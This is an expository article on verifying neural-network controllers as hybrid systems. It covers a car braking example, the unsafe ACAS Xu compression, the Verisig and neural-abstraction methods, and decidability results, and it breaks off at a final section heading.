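# Verifying neural network controllers in real-world environments with hybrid systems theory

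## Hybrid systems and the case for applying them to learned controllers

A hybrid system is one whose state changes both continuously, following differential equations, and in jumps at discrete moments. The usual simple example is a room with a thermostat. The temperature changes continuously, and the thermostat switches the heater on or off when the temperature crosses a threshold. Computer-controlled cars, aircraft, trains and surgical robots are also hybrid systems, because they move continuously while their software issues discrete commands. Hybrid systems theory provides models of such machines and methods for proving things about them, most often that they never enter a dangerous state.

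Hybrid systems theory developed in the 1990s around hand-written software. Today, a neural network may steer a drone or a car. A training procedure tunes the network's thousands or millions of parameters until its outputs score well. Nobody wrote down the rule the network follows, and reading the parameters does not reveal it. Researchers have therefore proposed treating the network as a component of a hybrid system and proving that the whole system never reaches an unsafe state.

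### The closed loop

As an example, a car is approaching a parked lorry on a straight road. Its state consists of its distance d to the lorry and its speed v. Once every control period of T seconds, a neural network receives d and v and outputs a command that stays in force until the next decision. The car can accelerate at A and brake at B, both in metres per second squared.

In control engineering, the plant is the physical part of the system, here the car, the road and the lorry, to the extent that they are modelled. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each affects the other. The controller's command changes the speed, which changes the distance, and the new speed and distance become the network's next input. When the controller is a neural network, the closed loop is called a neural network control system.

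A little school physics gives the condition for safety. A car that brakes at B from speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. If it accelerates for one more control period first, it covers vT + AT²/2 metres, reaches the speed v + AT, and only then starts to brake. Accelerating is therefore safe only if

d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) rearranges the same bound slightly and proves that a robot that respects it never hits a stationary obstacle. In the paper, B is the robot's guaranteed braking, and T is the longest possible delay between two decisions. Without a limit on this delay, no robot would be safe, because its controller might never run.

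With v = 20 m/s, B = 8 m/s², A = 3 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the car needs 25 m to stop if it brakes now and a little over 39 m if it accelerates for another half-second first. If the lorry is 30 m away, a single command to accelerate makes it impossible to stop in time. Half a second later the car is travelling at 21.5 m/s with less than 20 m to go, and even under full braking it hits the lorry at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

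### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the research on verifying neural networks analyzes the network alone, without a plant. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification. Open-loop verification checks whether the network's outputs have some property for a given set of inputs, for example whether an image classifier keeps its answer when a certain amount of noise disturbs the image. Closed-loop verification checks whether a dynamical system controlled by a neural network reaches its goal and avoids unsafe regions.

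The most popular open-loop property is robustness, which means that a small change of input causes only a small change of output. It has little to do with whether the car crashes. A network that outputs "accelerate" for every d and v is perfectly robust but always hits the lorry, while one that switches from full acceleration to full braking at exactly the right distance is safe, even though it fails the robustness test at that distance. More specific properties have the same problem. A proof that the network always brakes when the lorry is less than 20 m away doesn't guarantee safety at 20 m/s, because the car needs 25 m to stop. Whether the proved property is useful depends on v, B and T, which are not properties of the network.

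Disturbances can also accumulate in a closed loop, because each output shapes the next input (*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, 2023). Open-loop methods of the time were not enough for closed loops, since they worked with piecewise-linear constraints, which do not capture nonlinear plant dynamics. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018) therefore turned to hybrid systems in *Verisig*.

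The clearest documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design used a very large lookup table, and developers compressed an early prototype of the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. These networks became a standard benchmark for verification, but most of the work on them checked open-loop properties, such as whether the networks always advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

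In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started with every state that counts as a near mid-air collision (less than 500 ft of horizontal distance and no vertical separation) and computed backwards, second by second, which earlier states could lead there under the networks' commands. To keep the search finite, they rounded the state to a grid before running the networks, then replayed each suspicious path on the original system without rounding. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, advisories that take effect at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The search still found near-collisions, usually in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's track when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

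In another of Bak and Tran's cases, the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −π to π. The aircraft had barely moved, but this input to the network jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran regard the jump as a strong candidate for the root cause. A robustness proof would not have covered it, because such proofs only concern small changes in input.

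Open-loop tools are still useful, because an input-output property can be enough to prove safety if somebody has first derived it from the physics. In the car example, if the car starts where braking can still prevent a collision, and the network brakes in every state that violates the inequality, then the car never hits the lorry, however long it drives. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) takes this approach for a highway-driving network, using differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems. The proof must still account for the physics, which is the hard part of the problem. Open-loop verifiers compute their bounds in parallel on graphics processors and scale to large networks. According to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, closed-loop solvers do not yet handle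 the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications.

### The car as a hybrid automaton

To prove anything about the loop one needs a precise model of it. The standard one is the hybrid automaton, which consists of:

- a finite set of modes;
- a list of real-valued continuous variables, x = (x₁, …, xₙ);
- for each mode, a flow, meaning a differential equation x′ = f(x) that governs the variables while the mode is active;
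- for each mode, a condition that must hold as long as the mode is active, the mode invariant (not the same thing as an invariant in a safety proof, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside);
- jumps from mode to mode, each with a guard, the condition under which the jump may happen, and a reset, which assigns new values to the variables;
- a set of initial states.

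A run of the automaton starts in an initial state and follows the flow of the current mode. When a guard is true, the run may jump to a new mode, apply the reset, and follow the new mode's flow. The run must jump when the current mode's invariant is about to fail.

For the car, let the variables be d, v and a clock t that measures the time since the last decision. Let N(d, v) be the network's output, where a positive number means "accelerate" and any other number means "brake". Three modes are enough to model the car.

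| Mode | Flow | Mode invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | d′ = −v, v′ = A, t′ = 1 | t ≤ T |
| Braking | d′ = −v, v′ = −B, t′ = 1 | t ≤ T and v ≥ 0 |
| Stopped | d′ = 0, v′ = 0, t′ = 1 | t ≤ T |

When the clock reaches T, the controller makes a decision, whatever the current mode. If N(d, v) > 0, the automaton jumps to "accelerating". Otherwise it jumps to "braking" if the car is moving and to "stopped" if it is not. All these jumps reset t to 0 and leave d and v unchanged, since a car cannot change its position or speed in an instant. A further jump, with the guard v = 0 and no reset, leads from "braking" to "stopped", because brakes do not push a car backwards. The controller takes no part in this jump and registers the change only at its next decision, as in the highway model of Prebet and colleagues, which includes the same correction.

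The network appears in this automaton only in the guards. A hand-written controller's guard would be a one-line formula, perhaps the inequality above, but a learned controller's guard is N, a composition of hundreds or thousands of simple operations. Most of the technical work on the subject consists of finding ways to analyze N mathematically.

Hybrid automata can also model uncertainty. If the brakes grip less on a wet road, we replace v′ = −B with a range of possible decelerations. If decisions come irregularly but never more than T seconds apart (as Prebet and colleagues assume), the guard t = T becomes t ≤ T. The automaton then has many possible runs from the same starting state, and a proof has to cover all of them.

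### What a proof about the car states

The specification formally states what the system must always avoid or eventually reach. The car must avoid every state with d ≤ 0. A car that never sets off satisfies this, so the specification usually includes a goal too, such as coming to rest within 5 m of the lorry. Akinwande and colleagues define both parts in general form. Let I be the set of initial states, G the goal set, A(k) the set of unsafe states at step k, and X(k) the set of states the system can occupy at step k when it starts anywhere in I. The avoid property holds if X(k) and A(k) share no state at any step k up to the last. The reach property holds if, for each starting state in I, there is a step at which every state reachable from that starting state lies in G.

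Their model, like Bak and Tran's, moves in steps of fixed length and misses anything that happens between them. This hardly matters for the lorry, because a car that has driven through it has a negative d at the next step. But two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s, which the operating range of ACAS Xu permits, can cross a danger zone 1,000 ft wide in less than half a second, between two checks a second apart. A hybrid automaton covers every instant. Bak and Tran note that their analysis could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the starting set, a known technique.

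The reachable set is the set of all states that the system can be in at some time, given every allowed starting state and disturbance. Suppose that the car starts between 40 and 42 m from the lorry at 19 to 20 m/s, and brakes for one control period with the numbers used above. Its speed drops by 4 m/s, to between 15 and 16 m/s. It covers between 8.5 and 9 m, so d ends up between 31 and 33.5 m. The reachable set fills only part of the rectangle that these two ranges span. For example, a car still doing 16 m/s must have started at 20 m/s and covered 9 m, so it cannot be more than 33 m away. The rectangle is an over-approximation, which means that it contains the whole reachable set and some impossible states. Programs nearly always compute an over-approximation because the exact set soon becomes too complicated to store.

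An over-approximation can prove a system safe even though it includes states the system cannot reach. If the rectangle stays clear of the lorry, so does the car. If the rectangle touches the lorry, the car may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only unreachable states, so the program should report "unknown". A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided that the model is correct. A sound method may still raise false alarms, and it is useless if it raises them constantly.

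Verification programs can also fail to implement the mathematics behind them correctly. Bak and Tran mention that floating-point rounding can make some network verifiers unsound. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems from André Platzer's group, originally depended on about 66,000 lines of code, all of which had to be correct for its results to be trusted. Creighton (2018) reports in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* that its successor, KeYmaera X, reduces this trusted code to about 2,000 lines.

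Finally, a proof may cover only a limited length of time, called its time horizon. A proof that computes reachable sets for 20 consecutive control periods of half a second each covers only the first ten seconds. Even if the vehicle has stopped by then, the property could still fail later, because the network may output "accelerate" at the next decision. Some proofs have no time limit, but they need a different kind of reasoning.

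### How the idea entered AI safety

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a research agenda that came out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI, lists verification among its short-term priorities. It starts from successes with ordinary software, such as seL4, an operating-system kernel mathematically proven not to crash or perform unsafe operations. Such a proof assumes a fixed and known model of the machine that runs the software, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designer knows only partly at best. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that the verification of hybrid and robotic systems is "highly relevant but also faces the same difficulties".

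A hybrid automaton replaces the machine model with a model of the car and the road. This is progress, but somebody still has to know how the car and the road behave. Russell and colleagues give the general form of any such theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. When the assumptions are false, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees that the behaviour meets the requirements. They also mention a more modest aim, verifying only that the system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling the real environment.

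The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* is more favorable. Richard Mallah compiled it in January 2017 for a conference of the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It describes formal verification as hard to apply to physical systems, especially those not designed with verification in mind, but calls reachability analysis, hybrid discrete-continuous dynamics, and extensions of dL promising. That assessment is one sentence in a catalogue of well over a hundred research topics, and it comes with no results on learned controllers. The document also restricts reachability analysis to systems with a known model.

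Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write that a verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to prove. For driving, they write, the vehicle and its controller have to be modelled as a hybrid system. Because nobody can write a formal specification of "recognises pedestrians correctly", they propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Such a property does not mention the learned component. This gives another reason to verify the closed loop, because people can specify what they want at that level. They are much less hopeful about modelling the environment. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model that allows for everything produces so many false alarms that the verification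 becomes useless.

Platzer makes the most sustained case for hybrid systems in a 2014 MIRI interview, *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*. He argues that the discrete and continuous parts of a system can't be understood separately once they interact. Software that never crashes can still feed the wrong input to the physics, and the physics can't be analysed until that input is known. His examples are mistakes that competent people had missed. Somebody had shown him a model of the European Train Control System in which the point where a train starts to brake came from a few simulations, and a slightly higher speed produced a collision. Later work with KeYmaera proved that the system was free of collisions under explicit constraints on its parameters. A collaborator also used KeYmaera to find two subtle flaws in the controllers of a robot for skull-base surgery, although its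 developers had followed the best standards and scrutinised the controllers themselves. One flaw was a timing error due to the robot's inertia. Mitsch and colleagues also cite safety proofs for two-dimensional aircraft collision avoidance manoeuvres with constant forward speed and a constant rate of turn.

These are good reasons to verify control software as a hybrid system, but they are weaker evidence about neural networks, because the controllers in these examples were not learned and a person could read their rules. Platzer acknowledged to Creighton that the simplicity that makes a system predictable is "somewhat at odds with the flexibility" that artificial intelligence needs.

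In the interview, Platzer also answers the most obvious objection, that no model can anticipate what a robot will meet outdoors. Levitt had argued in 1999 that robots in open environments would therefore have to rely on decision theory instead of control theory. Platzer replies that decision theory needs even more models, including models of prior beliefs, of how perception changes them, and of the loss from each action. He argues that every prediction uses a model, even if it is hidden or data-driven, so it makes sense to make models flexible enough. This answers Levitt, but it does not show that an adequate model of a busy street exists. A present-day network trained on driving data can act on that street without anyone having written an explicit model, but a proof about the network's behavior requires one.

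### The argument and its weak points

Put together, the case looks like this.

1. What a car or a drone does to the world is continuous motion, and harm can occur at any instant of it.
2. The controller decides at discrete moments, and each command determines how the motion goes on, so nobody can judge the command without the motion or the motion without the command.
3. The possible situations are infinitely many, so no finite number of tests covers them.
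4. Somebody can write down a model of the plant and the sensors that includes everything that may really happen.
5. For the network actually in use, and for a long enough time, somebody can carry the proof through.

Unlike testing, a proof that models the closed loop as a hybrid system can establish that the controller never drives the system into an unsafe state.

The premises about continuous motion and discrete decisions are hard to dispute. The last two, about the model and about whether somebody can carry the proof through, are more doubtful, and advocates tend to pass over them more quickly. Large networks make the proof harder because N is harder to bound, and long time spans make it harder because errors in the computed sets can build up from step to step. Cameras and laser scanners cast doubt on the premise about the model, because the network receives an image instead of d and v,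 and the model has to describe mathematically how the road produces that image. They also make the proof harder, since networks that process images are big. Environments that nobody can model fully directly undermine the premise about the model.

The premise about testing has a different kind of opponent, who agrees that tests never cover everything and doubts that anything has to.

### Beside testing and statistical guarantees

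Mitsch and colleagues describe how field tests, simulation and proof complement each other. A field test uses the real robot in a real environment, so it needs no model, but it shows correctness only for the scenarios tested. Simulation makes scenarios easier to run but is less realistic. A proof covers all of the model's behaviour, often for whole ranges of parameters (such as every speed up to any maximum V), but it cannot show whether the model is realistic.

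The rarer a failure is, the more likely testing is to miss it, as simulations of ACAS Xu show. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude. On average, a batch contained 17 near-collisions, or roughly one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million encounters, so most batches contained no near-collisions. The simulations also missed failures at higher speeds. In the 150 million same-altitude encounters, no near-collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

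A record of one in 21 million is good enough for many purposes, but the figure depends on the distribution of encounters that the tester chose. An average can also hide the fact that a system causes some collisions while preventing many others. Bak and Tran make this criticism of the usual risk score, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system. General statistical theorems about learning do not solve these problems either. Russell and colleagues observe that the theorems mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and require prohibitively large samples even there.

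*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Purdue University, reviews the alternatives. Falsification is a directed search for a failing run. It needs few assumptions and scales well, but failing to find such a run does not prove that none exists. Certificate methods look for a function whose value shows that the system cannot cross from safe to unsafe states. They scale better than most methods, but they can express only a few kinds of property, and a certificate that is itself a trained network must also be verified. Reachability analysis, the most direct use of the car's automaton, handles both "avoid" and "reach" properties. Its main branch, which propagates sets of states forward through the network and the plant, depends on highly accurate, deterministic models. According to the survey, this branch has succeeded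 mostly in small simulated domains such as point masses, quadrotors and simplified cars.

Manganaris and colleagues expect the field to give up some certainty for scale. They consider probabilistic guarantees over short periods the most feasible option for long tasks in uncertain environments. Many current verifiers accept only fairly small feedforward networks, but the best robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. Run-time monitoring, which checks a controller as it operates and halts it when something looks wrong, gives no guarantee in advance, but it is already used on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

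## Turning a neural network into a hybrid system, and what can then be decided

Tools for hybrid automata are designed for short formulas in the guards and most of the complexity in the flows, so they can do little with the network N in the guards of the car's automaton. Verisig, a method from the University of Pennsylvania, rewrites the network as a hybrid automaton whose flows compute the network's arithmetic. A tool built for analysing physical motion can then process the network and the vehicle together.

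### One neuron as a differential equation

A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result x through an activation function. Ivanov and colleagues mainly consider the sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope at any point depends only on its value there, since s′ = s(1 − s).

To exploit this, they introduce an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1, and let g(t) = s(tx). At t = 0, g is s(0) = 0.5, whatever x is. At t = 1, g is s(x), the neuron's output. In between, the chain rule gives

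dg/dt = x · g(1 − g).

Starting at 0.5 and following this equation for one unit of time therefore gives the neuron's output. Tanh, the other common smooth activation, works the same way, with the equation dg/dt = x(1 − g²) and starting value 0.

One neuron in the paper's small example has inputs y₁ and y₂ and output s(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1). If y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1, then x = 0.9. The variable g starts at 0.5 with a slope of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, and reaches 0.611 at t = 0.5 and 0.711, which is s(0.9), at t = 1.

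This method is useful because verification deals with sets of inputs, though it is a roundabout way to evaluate a sigmoid for a single input. Suppose that y₁ ranges from 2 to 3 and y₂ from 1 to 2. Then x lies between 0.9 and 1.4, and g ends between 0.711 and 0.802. Reachability tools for hybrid systems could already enclose all solutions of a differential equation for a range of starting values.

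### From one neuron to the closed loop

Each layer of the network becomes a mode. The example network's second hidden neuron is s(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2), and the output u is three times the first neuron plus five times the second. The network's automaton has three modes.

| Mode | Flow | Jump to the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| q₀, input | none | at once; sets x₁ = 0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1, x₂ = 0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2, g₁ = g₂ = 0.5, t = 0 |
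| q₁, hidden layer | g₁′ = x₁g₁(1 − g₁), g₂′ = x₂g₂(1 − g₂), t′ = 1 | when t = 1; sets u = 3g₁ + 5g₂ |
| q₂, output | none | none |

For the input ranges above, u ends between 5.69 and 6.49. One can check this by hand because all the weights are positive, so the extreme outputs occur at the extreme inputs.

In general, a network with L layers and N neurons per layer becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N continuous states, plus a clock and the output. Each neuron in a layer needs one state for g and one for x, and the next layer reuses them, so a deeper network has more modes but the same number of continuous states. The translation is exact. For a given input, the only value u can have in the last mode is the network's true output. Any approximation comes from the tool that analyses the automaton.

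The last step joins this automaton to the plant's. In the car example, when the clock reaches T, the combined automaton enters q₀ with the current d and v instead of testing N(d, v) > 0 directly. It runs through the layers and produces a value u, which selects the next driving mode as N(d, v) did before. The distance, speed and physical clock stay fixed during this computation, so the model treats it as instantaneous.

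The result is an ordinary hybrid automaton. Ivanov and colleagues analysed it with Flow*, an existing tool that encloses reachable sets in Taylor models, which are polynomials with error bounds. Flow* handled a few hundred continuous states, while dReach, an alternative tool, handled no more than a few dozen variables on their examples.

### Two case studies

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward. An underpowered car starts in a valley and must first back up the opposite slope to gain enough momentum to climb the hill. The controller receives the car's position and velocity and outputs an acceleration u between −1 and 1. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1u², which penalizes hard acceleration. By convention, a controller has solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 random runs.

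Ivanov and colleagues set a stricter specification: at least 90 points from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Their network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Its behaviour varied widely with the starting position, and a computed set that covers all these behaviours soon becomes too large to be useful, so they cut the starting range into 13 slices. For 12 of them, Flow* proved the property and also that the car arrives within 112 steps. Each of these slices took 8 to 24 minutes, and together they took about three hours. The proof failed for the leftmost slice, from −0.6 to −0.59. When they ran the car from exactly −0.6, it scored 88. An average over random starts can easily hide such a shortfall, since this slice makes up only a twentieth of the range.

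In the second study, a network steers a quadrotor along a planned route between obstacles. It imitates a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises its next few moves and is too slow to run in flight. The network picks one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. It has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, so its automaton has four modes and 40 states for the neurons. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the quadrotor, starting anywhere in a square 10 cm wide, stays within 32 cm of its plan for 30 control steps, which is enough to reach the goal without a collision. They divided the square into 16 smaller ones, and the proofs took 11 to 59 minutes each, seven and a half hours in total.

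The quadrotor was the harder case because its controller chooses among separate actions. When the computed set contains states in which the network would choose different actions, the tool has to follow each choice, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even so, the physics model was simple, with six variables and no wind.

Ivanov and colleagues also timed Verisig on isolated networks with 2 to 10 layers of 16 to 128 neurons. For comparison, they encoded the same networks as mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The optimiser was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly because each additional layer repeats the same computation.

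### Replacing the motion with polynomials

Following g from t = 0 to t = 1 produces unneeded intermediate values. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) removed this step in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Their program first bounds the input x of each neuron. It then replaces the sigmoid on that range with a Taylor polynomial around the midpoint and uses Taylor's theorem to bound the error.

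In the example above, x lies between 0.9 and 1.4. The straight line 0.7595 + 0.1827(x − 1.15) stays within about 0.003 of the sigmoid on this range, and adding a quadratic term reduces the error to roughly 0.0001. The program can compute such a polynomial almost immediately, whereas the original method integrated a differential equation for every neuron at every control step. The network remains a hybrid automaton with one mode per layer, but its variables now change only in the jumps between modes.

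The new version was about ten times faster and no less precise. Most slices of Mountain Car took half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. On a cruise control benchmark, where a car must keep its distance from a braking car ahead for five seconds, each proof took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. For a small racing car in a corridor, proofs that had sometimes taken over a day finished in less than an hour. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor, because more of the computation concerns the plant, which the new method handles as before.

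The cruise control benchmark also tested the hybrid-systems idea itself. NNV, another verification tool, computes the network's outputs and the plant's motion in turn and converts between two kinds of sets. At comparable settings, Verisig took 50 to 100% longer than NNV, but by the end of the scenario NNV's sets were two to three times as large. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difference in size to Verisig treating the loop as one hybrid system, which avoids the conversions. This is direct evidence for the translation, though it comes from a single benchmark and from Verisig's own developers.

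### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

Verisig's differential equation depends on the sigmoid being smooth. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), is probably the most common activation function today, and it has a kink at zero with a straight line on each side. It leads to a hybrid system in a different way, because each ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output x.

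A toy controller for the car is N(d, v) = ReLU(d − 2v) − ReLU(v − 10). The lines d = 2v and v = 10 cut the plane of possible states into four regions. When both neurons are off, N = 0. When only the first is on, N = d − 2v, and when only the second is on, N = 10 − v. When both are on, N = d − 3v + 10. The controller follows a linear formula inside each region, so each region can serve as a mode of a hybrid automaton.

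The problem is the number of regions. A network with H hidden neurons has 2^H possible on-off patterns, about a trillion for 40 neurons, though many never occur. With two inputs and a single hidden layer, 40 neurons give 40 lines, which divide the plane into at most 821 regions. The count rises steeply with more inputs, and further layers subdivide the regions. In a closed loop, if a set of states lies across several regions, the analysis has to follow each piece through the plant, and the pieces may split again at the next decision. A ReLU network therefore gives an automaton with simple formulas but possibly a vast number of modes, while a sigmoid network gives one with few modes and curved flows.

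### Neural abstractions: replacing the plant with a network

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use the correspondence between ReLU networks and hybrid automata in the opposite direction. Their starting point is a plant whose equation x′ = f(x) is too nonlinear for the fastest tools, which handle only linear flows. They train a ReLU network M to imitate f and verify M in its place. The training alternates between two programs:

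1. A learner fits M to f at a finite set of sample states.
2. A solver looks through the whole region of interest for a state at which M and f differ by more than a chosen bound ε.
3. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that there is none, M is finished.

Every motion of the plant is then also a motion of the system x′ = M(x) + e, where e may be any error up to size ε. Abate and colleagues turn this system into a hybrid automaton with one mode for each on-off pattern that occurs, each governed by a linear differential equation plus the error term. The automaton's reachable set contains the plant's, so a safety proof for the automaton also holds for the plant.

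Approximating a nonlinear plant by an automaton with simpler flows is an old technique. The usual versions divide the state space into a grid and give each cell its own mode, so the number of modes grows quickly as the grid becomes finer. Abate and colleagues remark that modern tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred discrete states. A trained network can place its boundaries where the plant's behaviour requires them, so it needs fewer modes. Their network for a jet engine model had 26 hidden neurons and therefore 67 million possible activation patterns, but only eight occurred. They compared their method with Flow* on six models.

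| Model | Hidden neurons | Modes | Time with neural abstraction | Time with Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 26 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 28 | 12 | 308 s | error grew too large |
| Water tank | 12 | 6 | 49 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 22 | 32 | 59 s | no result |

Flow* was much faster on the first two. But it relies on derivatives, and in the two models called "non-Lipschitz" the derivatives are unbounded at some point, like the slope of a square root at zero. Neural abstractions don't need derivatives of f, and they succeeded on these two models. All six models are small, the time horizons are at most two time units, and none contains a neural controller. The two bottlenecks Abate and colleagues name are the solver's check of M and the number of modes the reachability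 tool can handle. If the controller were also a ReLU network, its regions would add to the number of modes.

### Why no algorithm settles every case

Verisig and neural abstractions both reduce verification to asking whether a hybrid automaton can reach an unsafe state. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly answer it for every hybrid automaton in finite time. Others had already shown undecidability for automata with three stopwatches, which are variables that either run at rate 1 or stand still. Henzinger and colleagues showed that the question is undecidable even with ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, or with clocks and any single variable that switches between two different constant rates.

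The proof uses an automaton to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal kind of program with two counters that hold whole numbers. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. These instructions are enough to express any computation, so no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever stops.

The automaton has modes for the lines of the program and a clock for each counter. It stores the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the clock values 2, 1, ½ and ¼, and so on, halving the clock value each time the counter goes up by one. To subtract one from a counter, the automaton doubles the clock value c using a variable z that can rise at rate 2 or rate 1. First z rises from 0 at rate 2 for c seconds and reaches 2c, and then the automaton copies 2c back into the clock with z running at rate 1. To add one, it halves c by using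 the two rates in the opposite order. The automaton reaches the mode for "stop" if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability for all hybrid automata would therefore also decide which programs stop, which no algorithm can do.

This construction represents large numbers as small fractions, so all its variables stay within fixed bounds. Confining the car to a short road with a speed limit would therefore not make the general problem decidable. But the construction needs infinite precision. A counter at 1,000 requires a clock that can hold 2^(−999) exactly, which no physical device can do. dReach takes advantage of this by answering a weaker question. For runs of bounded length, it either proves that the system is safe or reports that it would become unsafe if every condition were loosened by a small amount δ. This question is decidable for a large class of systems,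 including Verisig's translated networks, as Ivanov and colleagues point out. Decidability does not guarantee speed, however, and dReach managed only a few dozen variables in their tests.

Henzinger and colleagues also identified classes of automata for which an algorithm can decide reachability. The simplest are timed automata, in which every variable is a clock. A larger class is initialized rectangular automata, in which each variable may change at any rate within a fixed interval, as when the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 cm per second. The automaton never compares two variables, and a jump that changes a variable's range of rates must also give that variable a new value. Dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable.

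Even without a network, the car lies outside this class, because its distance to the lorry shrinks at the rate v, which is itself a variable, and its speed is not reset when the driver switches from accelerating to braking. The stopping-distance inequality and school physics are still enough to prove the car safe, but no general algorithm is guaranteed to find such a proof.

### The loop alone is enough

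*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proved that reachability is undecidable even with a very simple plant, a single starting state and whole-number weights. The plant only stores the controller's output and returns it as the next input. The controller is a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The three numbers passed around the loop hold a two-counter machine's current line and its two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, so running the loop runs the machine's program.

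The counters here are ordinary numbers that can grow without limit, and the proof depends on unlimited time. Over a fixed number of control periods, the problem is decidable for ReLU controllers if the plant is also piecewise linear. Each step then turns a set with flat faces into finitely many such sets, and a program can compute them all. Repeating this over more and more control periods gives a procedure that finds a path to an unsafe state whenever one exists. Schilling and Zimmermann prove the same for a wider class of plants, which includes simple models of adaptive cruise control. Finding unsafe paths is less useful than confirming safety, but on a safe system the procedure may run forever without confirming it.

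### How hard a single pass through the network is

With the loop removed, the question is whether some input in a given range can produce an output in a given bad range. This is decidable for ReLU networks, because a program can solve a linear problem for each on-off pattern. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the question is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired some details of the proof, mostly about how to represent real numbers. A proposed input is quick to check by running the network, but every known method of finding a bad one takes exponential time in the worst case.

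Verifying ReLU networks is hard in the worst case because they can encode logical puzzles. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for "true" and "false", small groups of neurons work as "and", "or" and "not", and the output can reach a certain value only if some choice of inputs satisfies the whole formula. A fast method for verifying all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. But networks trained to steer a car do not normally encode difficult puzzles, and verifiers often do much better on them than the worst-case theorem might suggest.

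Ivanov and colleagues proved that an algorithm exists for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, provided that each input has a known range and some of the numbers can be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts. This was not obvious, because the sigmoid contains an exponential. The proof removes the exponentials by substitution. For instance, if z₁ = e^(−y₁) and z₂ = e^(−y₂), then e^(−(3y₁ + 2y₂)) becomes z₁³z₂². The resulting question involves only polynomials, and a method found by the logician Alfred Tarski decides every such question about real numbers. The substitution fails with a second hidden layer, because the first layer's exponentials then appear in the exponents of the second.

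For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues showed that the question is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory is about how far numbers and their exponentials can be algebraically related. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that some such condition is hard to avoid. For networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation function, verification is decidable if and only if there is an algorithm that decides all statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski had raised that problem by the 1950s, and it was still open when the paper was written. However, if the computed bounds on the output may be off by a fixed ε, verification is NP-complete for sigmoid networks as well.

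### What this leaves for practical tools

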